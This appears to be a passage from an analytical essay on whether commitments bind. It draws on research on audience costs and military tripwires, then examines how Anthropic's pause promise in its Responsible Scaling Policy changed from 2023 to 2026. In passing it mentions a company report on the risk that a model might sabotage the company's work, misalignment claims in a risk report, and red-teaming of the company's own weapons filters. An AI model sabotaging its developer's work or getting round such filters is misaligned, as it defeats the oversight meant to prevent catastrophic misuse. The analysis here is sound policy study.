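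These results are discouraging for promises about AI. A company that wants to drop a safety commitment will usually have something new to cite, such as a rival's progress or fresh test results, and outsiders may be unable to check it. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is also more like a promise to stay out of a conflict than a threat to enter one, and the evidence that leaders are penalized for breaking a promise to stay out is weaker. Takei and Paolino (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 for *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* and again found a penalty for failing to carry out a threat, but none for entering a conflict after promising to stay out.

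Levy and colleagues suggest that wording may explain part of the difference. The threat in their study specified what would trigger American action, while the promise to stay out stated no conditions, so readers may have taken it to mean "for now". Participants were also more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who broke the promise to stay out had learned something new. If-then commitments about AI are less open to such readings because they state their conditions.

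### What people are punishing

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) separated two reasons people might disapprove of a leader who threatens force and then backs down. Some people dislike the inconsistency, and some dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger call disapproval of the threat a belligerence cost. The usual comparison, between a president who backs down and one who never made a threat, can't tell the two reasons apart. Researchers also need a third case, in which the president threatens force and follows through. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual comparison may exaggerate how much people care about inconsistency.

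In the study by Levy and colleagues, 53% of participants approved of the president who threatened and fought, and 51% approved of the one who stayed out. These figures show little sign of a belligerence cost, but the comparison is rough because it also reflects how many participants thought the war was worth fighting.

People may instead punish leaders mainly for failing. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* attributes most of the measured penalty to perceived incompetence, meaning that the leader failed to get the outcome people wanted. If so, a company that broke a safety promise and then released a popular product without any visible accident might lose very little.

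Concern for the national reputation also fits the results poorly, though many theorists regard it as the source of audience costs. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes an experiment in which Americans disapproved of leaders who backed down, even when the leaders were foreign and America's reputation was not at stake. The post also argues that the standard experimental design is biased towards finding audience costs.

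Even a real penalty for backing down may be too small to change a leader's decision. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz measured the approval a president loses by backing down, but not the approval lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating and 25 by fighting should still retreat. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome, including war. For an AI company, the equivalent comparison is between the criticism it would face for breaking a promise and the revenue, staff and influence it would lose by keeping it.

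Audience costs can make a threat more credible only if the other side expects voters to impose them. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm. The participants found public threats only slightly more convincing than private ones. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that most experiments have studied the public in the country making the threat, and that the public in the threatened country may see things differently.

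### Did audience costs matter in real crises?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. The most convincing evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use force, and they found no clear case of this. Their clearest example of an ultimatum combined with a show of force was the Suez crisis of 1956, in which the British government backed down and its public did not punish it for doing so.

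Snyder and Borghard argue, as does Reiter, that leaders prefer not to bind themselves. They cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that committed a government to something it was not already determined to do. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". They could then argue later that the opponent had not done what they had warned against, or that a minor response had fulfilled the threat. They could also point to changed circumstances. The Reagan administration, for example, backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

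Voters also care more about the policy than about consistency. During a confrontation with France in 1898 over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, seemed to make it harder for himself to back down by publishing his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. But giving way would have been unpopular even if he had published nothing, because the public was already furious with France and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing him to stand firm.

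The encyclopedia article *Audience cost* reports that the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and similarly found no evidence that the audience-cost mechanism had operated in them.

Defenders of the theory reply that researchers should expect this. Kenneth Schultz argues that the more backing down would hurt a leader, the less often anyone will observe that harm, because leaders avoid threats they may have to abandon. Alliances that deter attacks are missing from the wartime data for much the same reason. Snyder and Borghard accept that this could distort a count of punished leaders, but they object that leaders do sometimes abandon their threats, so researchers can see what happens to those leaders. They also argue that if audience costs had persuaded an opponent to give way, that opponent should have considered the threatening leader's position at home.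 They found that authoritarian governments did not reason as the theory requires.

The second objection is hard to answer because it applies to successful threats as well as failed ones. Sawada and colleagues, who build audience costs into their own model, also say there is less evidence that these costs are large enough to bind a government than that they exist. But Snyder and Borghard studied only threats made during crises. They took no position on promises and set aside commitments made well in advance, as most AI safety policies are. Their findings apply to AI companies mainly as a warning about vague wording and about audiences that care more about the result than the promise.

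### Does a broken promise damage later ones?

Backing down may also lead others to disbelieve a leader's next threat. Scholars disagree about whether governments judge one another by past conduct. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. An adversary that retreats has done what its opponent wanted, so the opponent attributes the retreat to circumstances rather than weakness. Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how governments assessed their opponents during crises and concluded that they looked at current power and interests and largely ignored the past.

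Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disputed this in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using data on many disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges afterwards. They also argued that studying decisions made within a crisis misses much of the effect of reputation, because a strong reputation may prevent the crisis from happening. Both sides could be partly right if past conduct influences whom a government challenges, while power and interests dominate its decisions once a confrontation has begun.

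The dispute is mostly about resolve, whereas AI companies need a reputation for restraint. In May 2024, Makito Takei tested something closer to restraint by telling 1,515 American adults that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half also learned that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Learning this reduced the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The fall for Japan was 5 points and not statistically significant. Mercer's theory predicts roughly this difference between a rival and an ally.

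Patell and Guest cite Takei's work to support the view that audience costs can make assurances credible. But the result was weaker on other measures, and learning of the broken commitment did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to work with either country. A company that breaks a safety promise might similarly lose the trust of people who were already suspicious of it, yet keep most of its customers.

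### Which audiences could punish an AI company?

These researchers studied governments, not AI companies, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference. For the mechanism to work, a company must make a clear public promise, and some audience must notice a breach and agree that it is one. That audience must also be able and willing to impose a penalty the company cares about.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which examines automated nuclear systems, reports experimental evidence from Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) that people punish leaders more for backing down from explicit threats than from ambiguous ones. Noticing a breach is often harder than making a commitment clear. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) models voters who have to learn about a policy's quality from politicians with motives of their own or from media that may be inaccurate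 or biased. People outside an AI company have a similar problem, because the company runs most of the tests and decides what to publish.

**Employees** are best placed to notice a broken promise. Some of them run the tests, know what the policy requires and can see when managers reinterpret it. They can also do the company real damage by leaving, since experienced researchers are hard to replace. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. This showed how much power employees can have, but they were not enforcing a safety promise. Employees who own shares also stand to gain from a profitable release. Those who care most about a promise may be the first to resign over it, which leaves fewer people inside to object to the next breach.

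Customers can switch to a competitor, but few will know whether a company ran a promised test, and many will welcome a more capable model. Employees may be their best source of information. Suppose employees would recognise a breach 90% of the time and could impose a loss of 10, while customers would recognise it 10% of the time and could impose a loss of 40. The expected penalty is then 13, with 9 from employees and 4 from customers. If employees could safely speak to journalists, and this raised the customers' chance of recognising a breach to 50%, the total would rise to 29. Confidentiality agreements can therefore weaken a promise by reducing the expected penalty for breaking it.

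Investors can withhold money and, if they hold enough votes, replace directors. But they also receive much of the profit from breaking a safety commitment, so they may welcome a breach. They have a reason to punish it only if they expect it to reduce the company's value, for instance through lawsuits or an accident.

Governments control the heaviest penalties, including fines, the loss of public contracts and restrictions on sales. But officials need access to evidence and, for many of these penalties, a legal basis for acting on a company's voluntary promise. They may also want the capability the company promised to withhold, particularly if they fear a foreign rival will get it first. The government may then excuse the breach or even ask for it.

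## Small garrisons abroad: whether tripwires bind the state that sends them

A government that doubts that others will believe its words can put soldiers where an attack would kill some of them. Political scientists call such a force a tripwire. It is too small to stop an invasion or slow it much, and is meant to make the government more certain to intervene afterward.

### The argument from Berlin

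Schelling gave the classic account of tripwires in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The Western powers kept up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin, about 7,000 of them American, deep inside East Germany. Schelling asked what so few could do against the Red Army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would put so much American pride and reputation at stake that the United States would have to respond. West Berlin was also too small for the Soviet Union to take bit by bit without being noticed.

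A treaty alone seemed weaker than a garrison because governments can find loopholes in a text. France, for example, argued its way out of its alliance with Czechoslovakia in 1938. A government would find it harder to explain away the deaths of its own soldiers. In the breach condition, their deaths raise the penalty for staying out (k), and since nobody could hide them, the chance that others recognise the breach (p) is close to 1.

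For a tripwire to bind the government that sends it, the attacker must hit the garrison rather than go round it. The deaths must then make the public demand a response, and the government must respond with war rather than sanctions or an evacuation. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 90%, 60% and 50%. The garrison would then draw its government into war only 27% of the time. That might still deter an attacker who fears a nuclear war, so Berlin was a favourable case for Schelling's argument. It would do much less to deter an attacker who expected a small war and could bear to lose it.

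The Soviet Union never invaded West Berlin, but the garrison there may not be the reason. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021) report that archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev intended to invade. In 1961, with refugees pouring out of East Germany, Soviet and East German officials discussed closing the border and did not mention invasion even as a contingency. This evidence weakens the best-known example of a successful tripwire but does not rule it out. Officials may have left invasion out because the garrison had long since made it unthinkable.

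### Quick conquest

Reiter and Poast argue that small deployments fail to deter attacks for two reasons. The deaths of the deployed troops may not create much pressure to fight, and even if they would, an attacker may hope to seize the territory before help arrives, which strategists call a fait accompli. Seizing the territory can give the attacker better defensive positions and new resources, which make a counterattack harder.

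Suppose a government would save 30 by staying out of a war and lose 20 for abandoning its ally. If deaths in the garrison raise that loss by 15, to 35, the government fights. But if the attacker already holds the whole country by the time the government decides, retaking it will be much bloodier, and staying out might save 50, so the government would stay out. A larger force could delay the attacker and keep the savings from staying out near 30.

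Their evidence consists of three case studies, with no statistical test: Korea in 1949, Korea in 1950 and Belgium in 1914. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, sought Stalin's support for an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, and gave the American presence as one of his main reasons.

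By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. American officials recognised that the reduction would leave only a "trip-wire". Kim went back to Moscow in 1950 and promised victory within days. Stalin agreed in April. He told Kim that the war had to be fast: "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses." North Korea invaded on 25 June.

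The tripwire clearly failed to deter the invasion, but the United States then sent a large army to Korea. The case is therefore better evidence of what Stalin and Kim thought they could get away with than of whether a garrison binds the government that sends it. The comparison with 1949 does not isolate the effect of fighting power, because 20,000 troops would also have made American involvement more certain. Other changes also complicate the comparison, including the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 and the Communist victory in the Chinese civil war that autumn.

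Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the war, but they reject a popular alternative explanation, that a speech by the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, emboldened Stalin. In the speech, given in January 1950, Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the line the United States would defend. Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed it as a "smokescreen" in internal discussions. Stalin also kept worrying about American intervention for months afterwards, which is why he insisted on speed.

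The Belgian case is clearer evidence that an attacker can fully believe in a response and still not be deterred, if it will come too late to matter. Germany planned in 1914 to defeat France quickly by marching through neutral Belgium. Its generals largely assumed that Britain would fight, but they invaded anyway because they expected British troops to arrive too late. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, had written in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the British army were already there. Reiter and Poast conclude that a substantial British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany and might have prevented the First World War. Nobody can test that, and Belgian neutrality made such a deployment politically difficult, but the generals' own papers support the narrower point about timing.

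### What soldiers' deaths do to public opinion

Schelling assumed that the public, or the government's concern for its reputation, would push a state to intervene if its garrison was attacked. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested this assumption. In their first experiment, described in a 2018 article on the website Good Authority, they showed 1,200 people recruited online five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 features of the scenarios at random to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

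| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim country | No US troops | About +3 |
| A few thousand US troops there | No US troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Even odds of success | Near-certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Near-certain success | About −15 |
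| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

In the experiment, a garrison's presence mattered about as much as a treaty, and far less than the war's likely outcome and casualties. This fits Reiter and Poast's worry about quick conquest, since a war to reverse a completed conquest is less likely to succeed and would bring more casualties. But the attackers in these scenarios had not struck the American troops, so the experiment tested only part of Schelling's argument.

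Musgrave and Ward ran two further experiments in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on American troops abroad increased support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to be motivated more by a desire for revenge than by concern for the country's reputation.

A survey from July 2024 found an effect of similar size. According to an article reposted by Vandenbroeck, the research organisation NORC asked 2,000 Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine that China had attacked an American aircraft carrier near an allied country. Half read that 250 sailors had died, and half that nobody had. Support for a counterstrike was 57% among those who read about deaths and 51% among the rest. Respondents cited reputation more than revenge, the reverse of what Musgrave and Ward found. However, people are not always good judges of their own motives.

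The 51% may be the more important figure, because it suggests that many Americans would want to retaliate for an attack on their forces even if it killed no one. But both groups read about an attack on an American ship, so the survey cannot show how much of that support came from the ship being American. An aircraft carrier is also a far more valuable target than a few hundred soldiers in a border town.

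In several cases, military deaths did not lead to war. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, there was no public outcry, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993. None of these forces was guarding an ally's border under a defence treaty, so the cases are only loosely comparable to Berlin. But they do show that governments have more ways to avoid war after such deaths than Schelling allowed.

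Deaths can also turn the public against a deployment. *Losing on the Home Front*, a study of the international force in Afghanistan, found that battlefield casualties increased news coverage of the conflict and public demands for withdrawal. The effect was much weaker when a big sporting event crowded the casualties out of the news. Afghanistan was a long war already under way, and people may react differently to the first deaths in a new one.

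Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein, who concludes from her research on revenge that a vengeful public supports a leader who is willing to go to war but does not force a reluctant one into it. If she is right, a tripwire does more to help a leader who already wants to fight than to compel one who doesn't. An adversary who believes the leader would prefer to stay out would then have little reason to fear the garrison.

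### The case for tripwires

The best defence of tripwires accepts that the garrison needs reserves behind it. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 dissertation from the University of Chicago, argues that a small force, at little initial cost, commits its government to intervene because nationalism operates in every country. The threat is credible when the government can send stronger forces to follow the first. Reiter and Poast take a similar position, but they want much more of the fighting power in place before the attack.

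Statistical evidence also suggests that troops deter better when they are stationed in the ally's own country. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found, in data since the Second World War, that deterrence failed less often for American allies with a larger share of American military power on their soil, and more often when American forces were nearby but outside the country. They argue that nearby forces keep the American government's options open and so leave others unsure what it will do. However, their measure covers all American capabilities, so it cannot show whether the troops deterred attacks because they were at risk or because they could fight. A token garrison might not have deterred attacks.

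Allies also have to decide whether to trust the guarantee, which depends on whether their protector would come (resolve) and whether it could help if it did (capability). A few hundred soldiers may be evidence of resolve but provide little capability. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg discuss Poland's proposal for a permanent American base, nicknamed Fort Trump, and argue that the United States would do better to rely on advanced unmanned weapons and offshore forces. These can provide real fighting power, and a president unwilling to risk soldiers' lives may be more willing to use them. But an ally may wonder how much a government cares if it has put no lives at risk, and Gartzke and Kagotani's results are a warning against moving forces offshore.

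NATO faces this choice in the Baltic states. In 2016 it agreed to send four battle groups of about 1,200 troops each to Poland and the Baltic countries. A RAND Corporation war game that year found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Ward describes a workshop on NATO's eastern flank where both officials and academics doubted that a tripwire was enough, and most of the officials wanted a larger military presence.

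Clingendael's *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026) argues that the forces reassure allies politically, but that drones and better surveillance now make them increasingly easy to find and hit, which could tempt Russia to strike first. The Dutch institute recommends dispersed equipment that is hard to detect and a limited but credible human presence. These recommendations are in tension because an attacker must know about a tripwire to be deterred by it, but a force needs to stay hidden to survive the first hours of a war.

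### Detecting, raising costs and responding automatically

Glenn Snyder, another early theorist of deterrence, pointed out in 1961 that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would be obvious without a tripwire to reveal it. The purpose of the troops was to implicate the nuclear powers more firmly than a treaty could. The word "tripwire" can therefore refer to two functions, revealing an attack and implicating the state that sent the troops. A third function, triggering the response automatically, is possible if the response needs no further decision.

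| Type of tripwire | What happens when someone crosses the line | Military example | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Others learn about it | A sensor on a border | A test showing that a model has a dangerous ability |
| Cost-raising | Doing nothing becomes more costly | Troops in the path of an invasion | A deposit that the developer forfeits if it carries on without safeguards |
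| Automatic | The response follows without a new decision | A machine that launches retaliation | A contract under which a cloud provider suspends access to the model |

Governments have mostly avoided automatic tripwires, which fits Reiter's argument that they prefer flexible commitments. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes in a summary of his 2025 book *Untied Hands* that governments rarely let computers start wars. Even in Berlin, an American president would have had to decide what to do after the first shots.

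A capability threshold in a company's safety policy is a detecting tripwire. When a model crosses it, the developer learns that the condition in its promise has been met. The test result doesn't itself increase the penalty for carrying on or prevent the release. The developer still has to weigh p × k against g, which has probably risen by then. Publishing the result raises p, but this makes little difference if nobody is ready to impose a penalty.

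The comparison with a garrison is too generous to AI developers in one way. In Berlin, a Soviet attack would have set off the tripwire, and the deaths of American soldiers would have needed no interpretation. An AI developer usually sets its own risk threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI does. It can choose an easier test, call the result inconclusive or move the threshold. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could make this harder, but they too can only detect a breach, and someone must still act on their findings.

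Something else therefore has to force the response. A deposit or a contract with customers can turn a threshold into a cost-raising tripwire if the loss is large compared with the value of the release. The research on garrisons is a reason not to count on public anger. If soldiers' deaths move opinion by only a few points, a technical report that a model has passed a biology test will probably move it less.

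An automatic response avoids the problem of weak incentives, but it makes testing mistakes more serious. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the halts will be false alarms. Developers have much the same reason to resist such a rule as governments have to resist committing to go to war automatically.

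A temporary halt would reduce the harm from a false alarm. For example, a failed test could suspend a release for 30 days, and an outside panel could lift the suspension early or extend it. The developer would then need someone else's agreement to go ahead, whereas most voluntary policies let it decide alone. The halt would have to come before the release, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

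## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, although its policy did not require it to.

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's frontier safety framework. Outsiders had some reason to take the promise seriously. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven people left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community.

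### The pause rule and its exceptions

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need. The promise to pause followed from this structure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to comply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

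The policy had one exception, for an extreme emergency, and a commercial rival having a better product did not count as one. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

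The second version, from October 2024, kept the promise but made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. To use this competitor clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate. Doing so would have been awkward for a company selling those models, so using the clause carried some penalty, as it should with a good escape clause. But Anthropic would have judged its rival's safeguards itself, usually without inside access to them.

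Anthropic rewrote or amended the policy eight times in less than three years, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Effective date | Main changes relevant to the pause promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards lag, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | It adds the competitor clause and replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold |
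| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | It stops promising to write the next level's tests by the time it builds models at the current level |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | It withdraws the pause promise and adds three commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | It makes clear that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit |
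| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | It gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | It revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | It revises the threshold for automated research and lets fewer employees see complete risk reports |

Anthropic gave technical reasons for many of these changes. Testing every three months, for example, had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so the second version allowed six months between tests. Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had not fully complied with the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged these lapses harmless. Most of the changes before 2026 are defensible on their own, but together they replaced specific rules with general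 standards, which are harder for outsiders to check.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The rule had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold for helping to make chemical or biological weapons, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards, and version 3.4 of the rewritten policy still contains a promise to maintain or improve them.

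This is evidence that the policy changed what the company did, although it comes from Anthropic itself. But Anthropic says it could introduce the safeguards at reasonable cost, so the gain from breaking the promise (g) was small. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about treaties, a good record of keeping easy obligations doesn't show whether a party will keep hard ones. Anthropic had also made the obligation slightly easier that month by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the safeguards had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

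The second version of the policy would have required more of Anthropic once a model could do much of the work of AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. A rewrite of that size takes longer than two weeks, so the determination probably did not cause it, but Anthropic made both decisions when it could see that its models were approaching the more demanding thresholds.

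### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but it withdrew the promise because it expected to face it, much as some states leave an alliance before anyone attacks their partner.

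In its announcement, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong since 2023. It had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, the American government had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth over AI safety.

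Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights from the most capable governments. RAND's researchers called that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

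A strict pause rule also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. If admitting it means stopping work for a year, the people who interpret the tests will be under pressure to find that the model falls just short. Removing the automatic consequence may make the assessments more honest. This is a serious argument when the threshold is ambiguous and the company does its own testing, but the company could also relieve that pressure by using outside testers and keeping the pause rule.

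The other reasons vary in strength. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would help by then, so the difficulty was not new. Ambiguity did not stop the company from complying in 2025, when it resolved its doubts in favour of caution. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause may not reduce the danger if it only changes which company builds a dangerous model.

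Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, made a fuller case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was "not a core goal" of such policies. He had hoped that companies' practices would become a minimum standard for regulation if political support was strong, and might be the best protection available if it was weak. He also wanted people to agree more about the risks and which safeguards would address them. On this view, the threat of a pause was mainly useful for getting companies to build safeguards on time.

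His earlier writing gives him some support. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he warned that responsible developers might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. But he did not make a developer's promise to delay conditional on what others did. A promise's credibility also depends less on what its designers hoped for than on what others could reasonably take it to mean.

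### The case against the change

Critics of the rewrite point out that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In an October 2023 post giving his personal view, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued that policies of this kind were "pauses done right". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, also describes the policy in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

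Some people also took jobs at Anthropic or defended it in public partly because they believed the policy meant it would stop if necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. Anthropic also says the policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months and influenced laws in several places. Anthropic had therefore already received much of the benefit of a firm promise when it withdrew the promise.

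Some critics point out, correctly, that Anthropic had not tied its hands as Schelling's buyer did with his bet. The buyer needed somebody else's consent to escape, while Anthropic's board could change the policy from the beginning. These critics conclude that a rule its author can rewrite was never a commitment. That goes a little too far, since the policy did affect the company's conduct in 2025, and publicly abandoning a promise can harm a company.

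GovAI reached a mixed verdict. It said Anthropic could pause, invoke the competitor clause or openly drop the promise. Pausing would have kept the commitment but lost ground to competitors. Invoking the clause would have required Anthropic to accuse a rival of endangering the world, and the evidence for that may not have existed in February 2026. But it would have left the rule in place for later, as a government can return to a trade agreement after using an escape clause. Dropping the promise ended the restraint but gave outsiders a more accurate idea of what Anthropic would do, which is better than keeping a promise on paper that the company privately no longer expects to honor.

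### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if AI can automate research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not steal or misuse their models. Anthropic's own, less demanding plan includes ambitious security research, complete records of critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee that the result will be safe.

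Anthropic publishes its safety targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports on its progress. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says only that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. Setting public goals can evidently help a company get work done, but Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could probably achieve and assessed the result itself.

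Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own), each of which a critic can dispute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disputed parts of this argument in October.

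Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Since April 2026 it must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission, asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information. They have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic need not wait for them before going ahead.

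Employees can also report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These rules make a breach more likely to be discovered. Version 3.4 makes discovery slightly less likely, because it requires Anthropic to show complete Risk Reports to only 200 employees, less than 4% of its staff of about 5,300, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. The others still see a version with minimal redactions.

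### Who judges the competitor clauses

Appendix A of the policy contains the only remaining promises to delay development because of risk. Each depends on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic must first conclude | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
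| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

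Anthropic judges whether all of these conditions are met, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. The competitor clause in the second version required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a reckless rival, so uncertainty about rivals favoured restraint. That uncertainty now counts against restraint, because the third version imposes no duty to delay unless Anthropic has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

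The most likely situation falls between the first two rows. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with weaker safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic's lead is too small for the first promise to apply, and because the rival's safeguards are weaker, the second does not apply either. The policy would therefore leave Anthropic free to continue. A gap this short is plausible. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

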